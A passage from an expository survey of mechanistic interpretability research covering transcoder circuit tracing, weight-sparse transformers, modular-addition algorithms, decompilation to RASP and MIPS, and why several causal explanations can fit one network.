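Goodfire applied the method to a behaviour that other researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this to MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, whose replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%.

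The graph correctly traced the prediction back to the "11" in "1711", and the most influential features favoured larger numbers. One of these features was usually active just before the later dates in a list, even when the dates were in Roman numerals. Identifying these features with the graph did not require the carefully designed experiments used in the earlier study.

However, the features didn't behave much like a comparison. For the prompt with 1711, the feature that contributed most to "18" raised the scores of years after 12, as it should. But it did much the same whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 after a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was exactly 11, which is closer to a memorized case than to a rule. A third, ranked 14th of 137, favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth favoured even numbers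 after odd ones and was most active in the middle of phrases such as "pros and cons".

It isn't clear how much of the discrepancy the transcoder caused. Goodfire selected the features using one prompt, while the earlier study combined many. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect in isolation, with a technique designed for ordinary neurons. The earlier account was incomplete, so some of the unexpected features could be real. Still, someone with only this graph would have struggled to work out that the model compares two numbers.

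### Substitutes that skip steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason to expect some of these mismatches. It describes a two-layer network with hand-set weights that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

for inputs of +1 or −1. The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it had no active features in the second layer. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table that gave the final answer directly. Ordinary transcoders, trained on the same data, recovered the two steps.

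The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut for the same reason it causes absorption in sparse autoencoders. One feature that writes to two layers incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features, so once a first-layer feature is active, it can also perform a later layer's computation with little added penalty.

Something similar may happen in real models. When Gemma-2-2B recited the MIT software licence, the two kinds of transcoder gave different explanations for why it produced the word "sell". The per-layer graph showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features specific to the licence. In the cross-layer graph, the model seemed simply to have memorized the text. The verb features also responded to lists in other texts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", so they appear to be real. But nobody knows the model's actual mechanism, and the paper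 accepts that the cross-layer graph could be correct.

Researchers can also trace circuits without replacing the MLPs. Arora and colleagues found neurons to be as sparse as autoencoder features and built a circuit-tracing method that uses the neurons themselves. This avoids the transcoder's errors and shortcuts, but the neurons still need to be readable.

### Training a network to have small circuits

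*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, describes models trained to be easier to read without substitutes. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a network has few connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

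They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, *dense* models with the same loss on the training text.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, where a node is one neuron or one channel in an attention head or the residual stream. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.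 Gao and colleagues found that, in general, removing only a circuit's nodes from the full network severely damaged performance on the task.

Another circuit, with seven nodes and four connections in its simplified form, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. This suggests that the model will make mistakes on long lists, because the average falls as tokens are added. If the detector's value is 1 at each opening bracket, two brackets in ten tokens average 0.2 and one bracket averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the circuit would treat them as one. Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists, and the full model did fail on them, as did dense models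 of similar ability. The circuit therefore made it possible to predict errors on prompts that nobody had yet tried, whereas an attribution graph describes only one prompt.

Gao and colleagues chose three simple-looking circuits to examine closely, and each took about a day's work. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as dense models of comparable ability. For a given number of weights, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

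They therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate activations between the two models before each attention layer and each MLP. Training rewarded accurate translation and also required the dense model's predictions to be preserved when a run switched from one model to the other partway through.

In the first test, Gao and colleagues changed a sparse channel that represents the type of quotation mark, translated the change through the bridge and applied it to a four-layer dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, a similar change made the model more likely to put a colon after "return True", as if the line had begun with "while", but the effect was weaker. These results suggest that the dense model represents the same properties,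 but they don't show that it computes them with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary.

### Checking the small circuits

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the circuits didn't always show what the full model did. Drori made up a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Since the search found a circuit for a task the model never learned, its circuits for real tasks may also include computations that the full model doesn't perform.

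A second test used sentences in which "him" or "her" should match the first of two names. In the examples used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name worked just as well. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. The 77 successful searches differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data, but many returned circuits that did rely on the shortcut and failed almost completely on the same-gender sentences.

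Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Drori also replaced removed values with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects averages would have given more faithful circuits, but the "he" or "she" circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

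The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights with a rule that passed on the text used to write the rule, and the share with a rule that passed reliably on new text.

| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Most of the dense models' rules failed on new text, so sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to understand. But even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

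## Turning a network into an explicit algorithm

Researchers have written down the whole computation of a few small networks as a formula or a runnable program. These networks all perform tasks that people already know how to solve, which makes the algorithm easier to recognize. The best-studied task is modular addition.

### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Clocks work modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The last-digit route in Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic is addition modulo 10. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, a prime number, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized these pairs but learned to answer the others only much later, a delayed jump known as *grokking*.

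The trained network arranges the numbers around circles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it places the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. It then does the following:

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in the embedding.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

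3. For every possible answer c, calculate

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

4. Do this for several frequencies, add up the results, and choose the c with the highest total.

Step 3 needs no further non-linear work, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store.

The total for a candidate answer c is a sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), one for each frequency k. A term reaches its maximum of 1 only when k(a + b − c)/p is a whole number. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every term equals 1. If c is any other answer, p does not divide a + b − c, and it does not divide k because k lies between 1 and p − 1. A prime that divides neither of two numbers cannot divide their product, so every term is less than 1. With five frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and all the others score less.

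Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1.

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but only by 0.38. Adding the second increases the lead to 1.60, because different wrong answers score close to the right one at each frequency. With p = 113, a single frequency would give the right answer a lead of only 0.0015, which a little noise could easily erase. Nanda and colleagues' network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

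McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p. By their bound, when p = 113, four frequencies chosen at random give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer scores more than 0.4 above every other answer. When p is a million, twelve frequencies give the same chance of a margin above 1.2.

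McCracken and colleagues compare the method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency also narrows down the answer, but less precisely than a remainder does. In the table, k = 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and k = 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 has a positive score at both frequencies.

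### Checking the formula against the network

Nanda and colleagues found signs of this algorithm throughout the weights. The matrix that turns MLP activations into scores has 113 rows, but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, account for nearly all of it, leaving a remainder with less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along each of these directions, the formula for the summed angle explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations.

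They then changed the network to test whether it relies on these patterns:

| Change | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas | rises 3% |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | falls 50% |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | rises sharply |
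| Remove all the other frequencies from the scores | falls 70% |

The improvements show that the network contains clutter that the formula leaves out. They also mean that the formula does not match the network exactly, but the original loss was so small (0.00000024) that the differences hardly affect the answers.

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues track its development. They measured the network's performance throughout training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. The circular algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorized answers. Someone who looked only at the outputs would have thought the network learned to add all at once.

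*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, where changing the weights confirmed that high accuracy depends on the Fourier frequencies.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is now called the *clock* because it adds angles. Step 2 requires multiplication, which attention can perform because it multiplies content by attention weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and held the attention weights constant in some of them. Those networks still learned to add perfectly, but apparently by a different algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues called the *pizza*.

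The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, in the direction the hour hand points at half past twelve. Doubling that angle gives 1 o'clock, the right answer. The numbers 4 and 9 have the same sum, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at half past six, so doubling its angle also gives 1 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and that line defines a pair of opposite pizza slices.

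ReLU neurons can double an angle approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). No multiplication is necessary. The two algorithms give the answer c different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 10 and 4 and 11 and 5 both have their midpoint at the centre of the clock face, although the first pair sums to 2 and the second to 4. One circle can't distinguish these pairs, so a pizza network needs other frequencies, which place the numbers differently.

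Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in each network's embedding. With one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. That network answered 33% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91% with three, while a network with ordinary attention answered every pair correctly with three. As they increased the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched quite abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths.

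Later work disputes whether there are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues analysed groups of neurons that share a frequency in Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks. In a true clock, the signals entering these neurons should trace a circle. In both networks, the signals filled a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of their variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

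This mainly changes the middle of Nanda and colleagues' account. The circles, frequencies and output weights remain, but the neurons seem to receive a sum of one wave for a and another for b, without the products in step 2. McCracken and colleagues may be right that all the versions are instances of the approximate remainder method, but that description is looser and doesn't explain why Zhong and colleagues' two networks scored so differently on their tests. In the ordinary-attention network, the right answer's score depended far less on the difference between a and b than in the other.

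Some networks may not use circles of this kind, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. By Zhong and colleagues' strict test, only 34% of their one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. They left the other solutions largely unexplained, including some that arrange the numbers along a line.

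### A programming language that mirrors a transformer

Reverse engineering the modular-addition network took a lot of manual work, and it helped that the algorithm used familiar trigonometry. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automated most of the process in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Other researchers had already built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. Huang and colleagues did the reverse, called *decompilation*, by turning ordinary trained transformers into RASP programs.

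Their version of the language, D-RASP, has four main operations:

| Operation | Part of the transformer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| select | attention | scores how well each position so far matches the current one |
| aggregate | attention | averages a variable over those positions, weighted by the scores |
| element-wise operation | MLP | applies a function at each position separately |
| project | output weights | turns a variable into a score for each possible next token |

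Every program starts with two variables, *token* and *pos*, which record the token at each position and the position's number. Each value is a list of zeros with a single 1, so the rows and columns of a program's matrices have specific meanings, unlike those of the original weights. For instance, if a select operation compares tokens, the entry in row 14 and column 23 is how strongly token 14 attends to token 23.

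### An exact translation, and how to shorten it

The residual stream is a sum, so it can be separated into the contributions that arrived by different routes. One obstacle is *layer normalization*, the rescaling step that earlier examples ignored. It divides the stream by its spread, so the size of each contribution depends on all the others. If one part of the network writes (3, −3) to an otherwise empty stream, rescaling turns it into (1, −1). If another part also writes (1, −1), the first part's contribution after rescaling is only (0.75, −0.75).

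Huang and colleagues replace the changing spread with a constant, which makes the step linear. They prove that any GPT-2-type transformer for which this replacement is exact has a D-RASP program that gives the same output on every input, and they show how to calculate the program from the weights. In practice, they train the constants to change the network as little as possible, and the translation is only as accurate as that approximation.

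The exact program is usually far too long to read because it needs a separate variable for every route. In a network with four heads per layer, each head adds a copy of every existing variable, so the heads multiply the number of variables by five. Splitting the MLP into one operation per variable then doubles that number. Two variables therefore become 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four, and each head needs a select line for every pair of variables it receives. For two networks trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the one-layer network's program had 56 lines and the four-layer network's had 16,201,616.

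Three steps shorten the program:

1. **Pruning.** An optimizer learns which connections can be replaced by constants. It is rewarded for removing connections and penalized for changing the network's predictions. It works first on whole heads and MLPs, then on individual routes, and then on pairs of variables in select operations, so nobody has to write out millions of lines.
2. **Simplifying the MLPs.** The program tries to split each MLP into functions of one variable, and to replace each function with a named one from a library, such as "keep only the largest entry".
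3. **Simplifying the matrices.** Where possible, named operations such as "the same token" or "the position before" replace learned matrices. Otherwise the program tries to make the matrix sparse, with whole-number entries.

Pruning reduced both the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program to the same three lines. The first line averages the token variable over the whole string, which gives each character's share. The second uses these shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into a prediction. In "abbcb", *b* has the highest share, 0.6, so the program predicts *b*. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks on this task from different random seeds. The networks' pruned graphs took seven different forms, but all ten gave the same program, because the program doesn't specify which layer or head performs each step.

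The library supplied 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP functions in the final programs. The rest have no names, so people still have to interpret them, usually by looking at a matrix or a table of sample inputs and outputs.

### A program that copies

One of the clearest results comes from a transformer trained to copy a list of numbers in which no number appears twice. Its input is a start marker, the list and a separator. It then has to repeat the list and finish with an end marker. The extracted program consists entirely of named operations:

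1. At every position, select the position before.
2. Store the token found there as a new variable, *previous*.
3. Select the positions where *previous* equals the current token.
4. Retrieve the token at the selected position.
5. Give that token a high score as the next output.
6. Add a fixed bonus for the end marker.
7. Turn the scores into a prediction.

For the list 14, 23, 6, 9, the second line produces this:

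| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *previous* | none | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

A special rule makes the separator retrieve the first number, so the network outputs 14. With 14 as the current token, the third line selects the position where *previous* is 14. That position holds 23, so the network outputs 23. In the same way, 23 leads to 6, and 6 to 9. After 9 there are no more numbers to retrieve, so the bonus makes the network output the end marker.

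The program also shows why the numbers must all be different. In the list 14, 23, 14, 9, two positions have 14 as their *previous* value, so the program would retrieve both 23 and 9 with equal weight instead of a single next number.

The induction heads in the indirect-object circuit use this same lookup. A circuit for the copying task, however, would have to connect the output to every position where the matching number might be, and it would work only for lists of one length. The program handles lists of different lengths with the same few lines.

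### Which networks can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of random inputs up to 150 tokens long. The two match on an input only if they agree on every prediction of the kind scored in training. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, so the test also covers lengths that were new to them. For each task, the table shows the results for the network that generalized best to longer inputs. The formal languages are sets of strings defined by simple rules.

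| | Generalized to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalize | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Theorists had conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program, and these results suggest that generalizing networks often implement such a program. The three algorithmic tasks on which no network generalized were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

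The link between generalization and successful decompilation is imperfect. When Huang and colleagues retrained networks with other random seeds, they decompiled a few that did not generalize, including two that had to find the majority in three interleaved strings. They also failed to decompile three networks that did generalize, which copied strings with no repeated pairs of neighbouring symbols.

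Huang and colleagues tested whether networks that fail on long inputs are hard to decompile only because their mistakes are erratic. They took six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on the longest ones, and required the extracted program to match the network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three networks could then be decompiled. The other three still could not, so even their correct answers seem to come from something more complicated than a short program of this kind.

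The method failed on five generalizing networks for formal languages because making layer normalization linear changed their answers too much. One of the five languages consists of balanced brackets nested at most three deep. The method succeeded for maximum depths of two, four and twelve, so the failure came from that network's solution rather than from bracket matching in general.

The program for depth four avoids the weakness of Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, which failed on long lists. Both use an average, but the program compares it with the start marker's share of the tokens instead of a fixed threshold. That share shrinks at the same rate as the average as the list grows. With two brackets open, the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is 2/11 after 11 tokens and 2/41 after 41. The start marker's share is 1/11 and then 1/41, so the difference is twice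 the marker's share in both cases. The program allows another opening bracket as long as the difference is less than four times the marker's share.

The 90% threshold is fairly lenient for programs that people might want to use in place of the network. On average, the programs matched the network on 95% of inputs, so they still disagreed with it somewhere on one input in twenty.

### Python programs from recurrent networks

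An earlier system, MIPS, produced ordinary Python code from recurrent networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, designed it to work without human help:

1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that performs the task perfectly on test inputs.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. Group the state vectors into clusters and label each cluster with whole numbers or bits.
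4. Find short formulas for how the labels change with each input, and put them in a Python loop.

The third step relies on regular spacing. If one number in the state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2. The network is in effect storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Weiss and colleagues had also grouped state vectors, to extract automata. An automaton lists its states one by one, whereas a formula can cover any number of them.

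For a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 state vectors fell into four tight clusters. MIPS labelled them with two bits, the current output digit and the carry:

new digit = carry XOR first bit XOR second bit

new carry = 1 if carry + first bit + second bit is more than 1, otherwise 0

The ordinary schoolbook method adds 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary) from right to left. The first column gives 0 and carries 1, the second also gives 0 and carries 1, and the third gives 1, so the result is 100, or 4. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network, which they only tested.

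The second step makes the program much easier to read. For a network that adds up its last five inputs, MIPS without this step produced a program full of constants such as 198, −187 and 483, and nothing in it resembled the task. With the step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, with 100% accuracy required. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs and three attempts. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but the failures of MIPS are still informative. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in the 30 cases where MIPS failed, a network had learned a working solution that MIPS could not turn into an explicit algorithm.

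MIPS often failed on tasks similar to ones it solved. It solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues found two main causes. Noise could blur the clusters slightly, and a few wrong entries in the table of states were enough to prevent MIPS from finding a formula. Other networks, such as those that tracked the most common number so far, stored information in continuously varying quantities that don't form clusters.

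### Why a whole language model is out of reach

Each of these networks learned one narrow task. A language model stores grammar, facts and thousands of skills in the same weights, and Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that any simple RASP program could express all of them. A program that could answer as many factual questions as a language model would also have to contain the facts needed to answer them.

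The size of the exact translation is another problem. By Huang and colleagues' formula for program length, a network with the twelve layers and twelve heads per layer of GPT-2 small would need about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but it produces a readable program only if a very small part of the network is enough to reproduce its behaviour. The method also assumes an older position encoding that most current language models don't use. Layer normalization may be less of an obstacle, because other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work almost as well without its non-linear part.

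Language models might still contain short programs for individual tasks. Induction heads are the best evidence for this, since they do essentially what the copying program does. Huang and colleagues leave the search for other such programs to future work. That search would require separating the parts that perform one task from the rest of the model, and even the circuits for a single task can differ from prompt to prompt.

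Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to get more use out of the programs researchers can extract. They note that it is difficult to write down a complete algorithm for next-token prediction, so they test whether two networks use the same algorithm without stating it. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then check whether the activations of one network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other network's variants. If they don't, the two networks probably share an algorithm.

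On the indirect-object task, similarity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.73 among Pythia models, 0.92 among GPT-2 models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia. The high similarity among Pythia models suggests that an account of this task in one with 160 million parameters would also apply to one with 2.8 billion. But someone would still have to work out the algorithm for the small model and repeat the comparison for every other task.

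## Why several explanations can fit the same network

An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence and the chosen criteria single it out from its rivals. The term comes from statistics. The exact weights of a ReLU network, for example, aren't identifiable from queries, but that ambiguity is mostly harmless. A more troubling ambiguity is that several accounts of what the weights do may pass the same tests, even when a researcher can read all the weights. The dispute over the clock and the pizza was one example. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions another, in which two teams studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right.

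### Testing an account by swapping values

*Causal abstraction* defines precisely when an account matches a network's mechanism. The account is a small causal model, a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from those before it. A *map* links each variable to part of the network and translates activations into the variable's values. Researchers then perform matching interchange interventions, like those on the XOR network, in both the account and the network. The altered run starts from a *base* input, and the swapped-in value comes from a *source* input. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the account and the network give the same output.

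*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates this with a small Boolean algorithm and a network whose output counts as "true" if it is above zero. Here is an example of the same kind. The account has three variables:

V1 = the first input is true

V2 = the second input is true

V3 = V1 AND V2

The network takes inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, and computes

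h1 = 2p + q

h2 = p + 2q

y = h1 + h2 − 5

The output y is 1 for (1, 1) and negative for the other three inputs, so the network computes AND correctly.

The obvious map ties V1 to h1 and V2 to h2. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping V1 makes it true in the account. V2 is already true, so V3 becomes true. In the network, the same swap raises h1 from 1 to 2 and leaves h2 at 2, so y is −1, or "false". Across all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, the network and the account agree on 13 swaps of V1, or 81%, compared with 75% for a network that always output "false".

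A better map ties V1 to (2·h1 − h2)/3, which equals p, and V2 to (2·h2 − h1)/3, which equals q. The same swap now raises the first combination from 0 to 1 and leaves the second at 1, so h1 and h2 are both 3 and y is 1, or "true". With this map, all 16 swaps agree. In a large network nobody could find the right combinations by eye, so *distributed alignment search* trains a map, usually a rotation of the activations, to make as many swaps as possible agree.

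A second account also passes, in which the network counts the true inputs and checks whether the count is two. This account maps the count to (h1 + h2)/3. The two accounts are compatible, since the network could compute the count from V1 and V2 and then use it to get the answer, but other competing accounts are harder to combine.

*Causal scrubbing*, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposed in 2022, is a related test. It makes only those changes that shouldn't matter if the account is right, and measures how much of the network's performance survives. Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 carries only the first input. Then replacing h1's value in a run on (1, 1) with its value on (1, 0) shouldn't change the answer. But this replaces 3 with 2, which lowers y from 1 to 0 and changes the answer to "false", so the hypothesis is wrong. A vague account can pass easily, because if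 every detail of the input might matter to every part, the account allows no replacements and performance can't fall.

### Counting the accounts that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check candidate accounts exhaustively. The networks computed logic gates such as XOR and had two inputs and two hidden layers of two to five neurons each. The researchers tried both of the strategies common in the field:

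- **Where, then what.** List the possible circuits and keep those that compute the gate perfectly by themselves. Then look for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with the readings of the neurons that feed it.
- **What, then where.** Write down algorithms for the gate. Then search for groups of neurons that match an algorithm's variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

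One XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer contained 85 perfect circuits. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

The AND network has so many readings because a researcher has to pick a threshold to read a neuron as a logic gate. On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), h1 takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. With a threshold between 0 and 1, it computes OR. Between 1 and 2, it copies the first input, and between 2 and 3, it computes AND. If each of six neurons had three possible readings, there would be 729 combinations, before discarding the inconsistent ones.

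As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers tested only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network in this experiment.

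The counts partly exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as separate even if they differ by only one superfluous connection or implement the same algorithm in different places. But different algorithms also passed the tests, and choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

It isn't clear how far this applies to large models. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits.

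### When the map does the work

The maps for the AND network were simple weighted sums. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, the test becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, provided that:

1. the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
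2. no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
3. at every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it;
4. the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order;
5. the network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The second, for instance, almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. It means that the input can always be recovered from the activations, so a complicated enough map can look up what the algorithm would do with that input. By the third condition, the map can then produce activations that lead to the required output, so in effect the map runs the algorithm and the network only passes on the result.

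This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps for the indirect-object task, using an account with a single variable, which records the order in which the two names recur. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with Pythia language models that still had their random starting weights and couldn't do the task at all.

Researchers can address this by restricting the map, for example to linear functions. Linear maps came close to 100% only for the fully trained model, and their scores tracked the model's ability during training. But this restriction assumes that networks store information as directions, and there is good evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Researchers who use only linear maps may therefore miss a real mechanism, but if they allow any map, they can fit whatever explanation they like.

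*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can mislead as well. Suppose one number in a model's activations, g, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and no later part of the model uses it. Another number, n, determines the verb: "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1.

A linear map can also describe the activations by g and the difference n − g, because those two numbers determine n. For "The man next to the counter", g is −1 and the difference is 0. If we swap in g = 1 from a sentence about a woman and hold the difference at 0, n rises to 1, and the model predicts "are". The test suggests that the model chooses plural verbs for women, although the model never uses g. The map has linked a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that affects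 the output.

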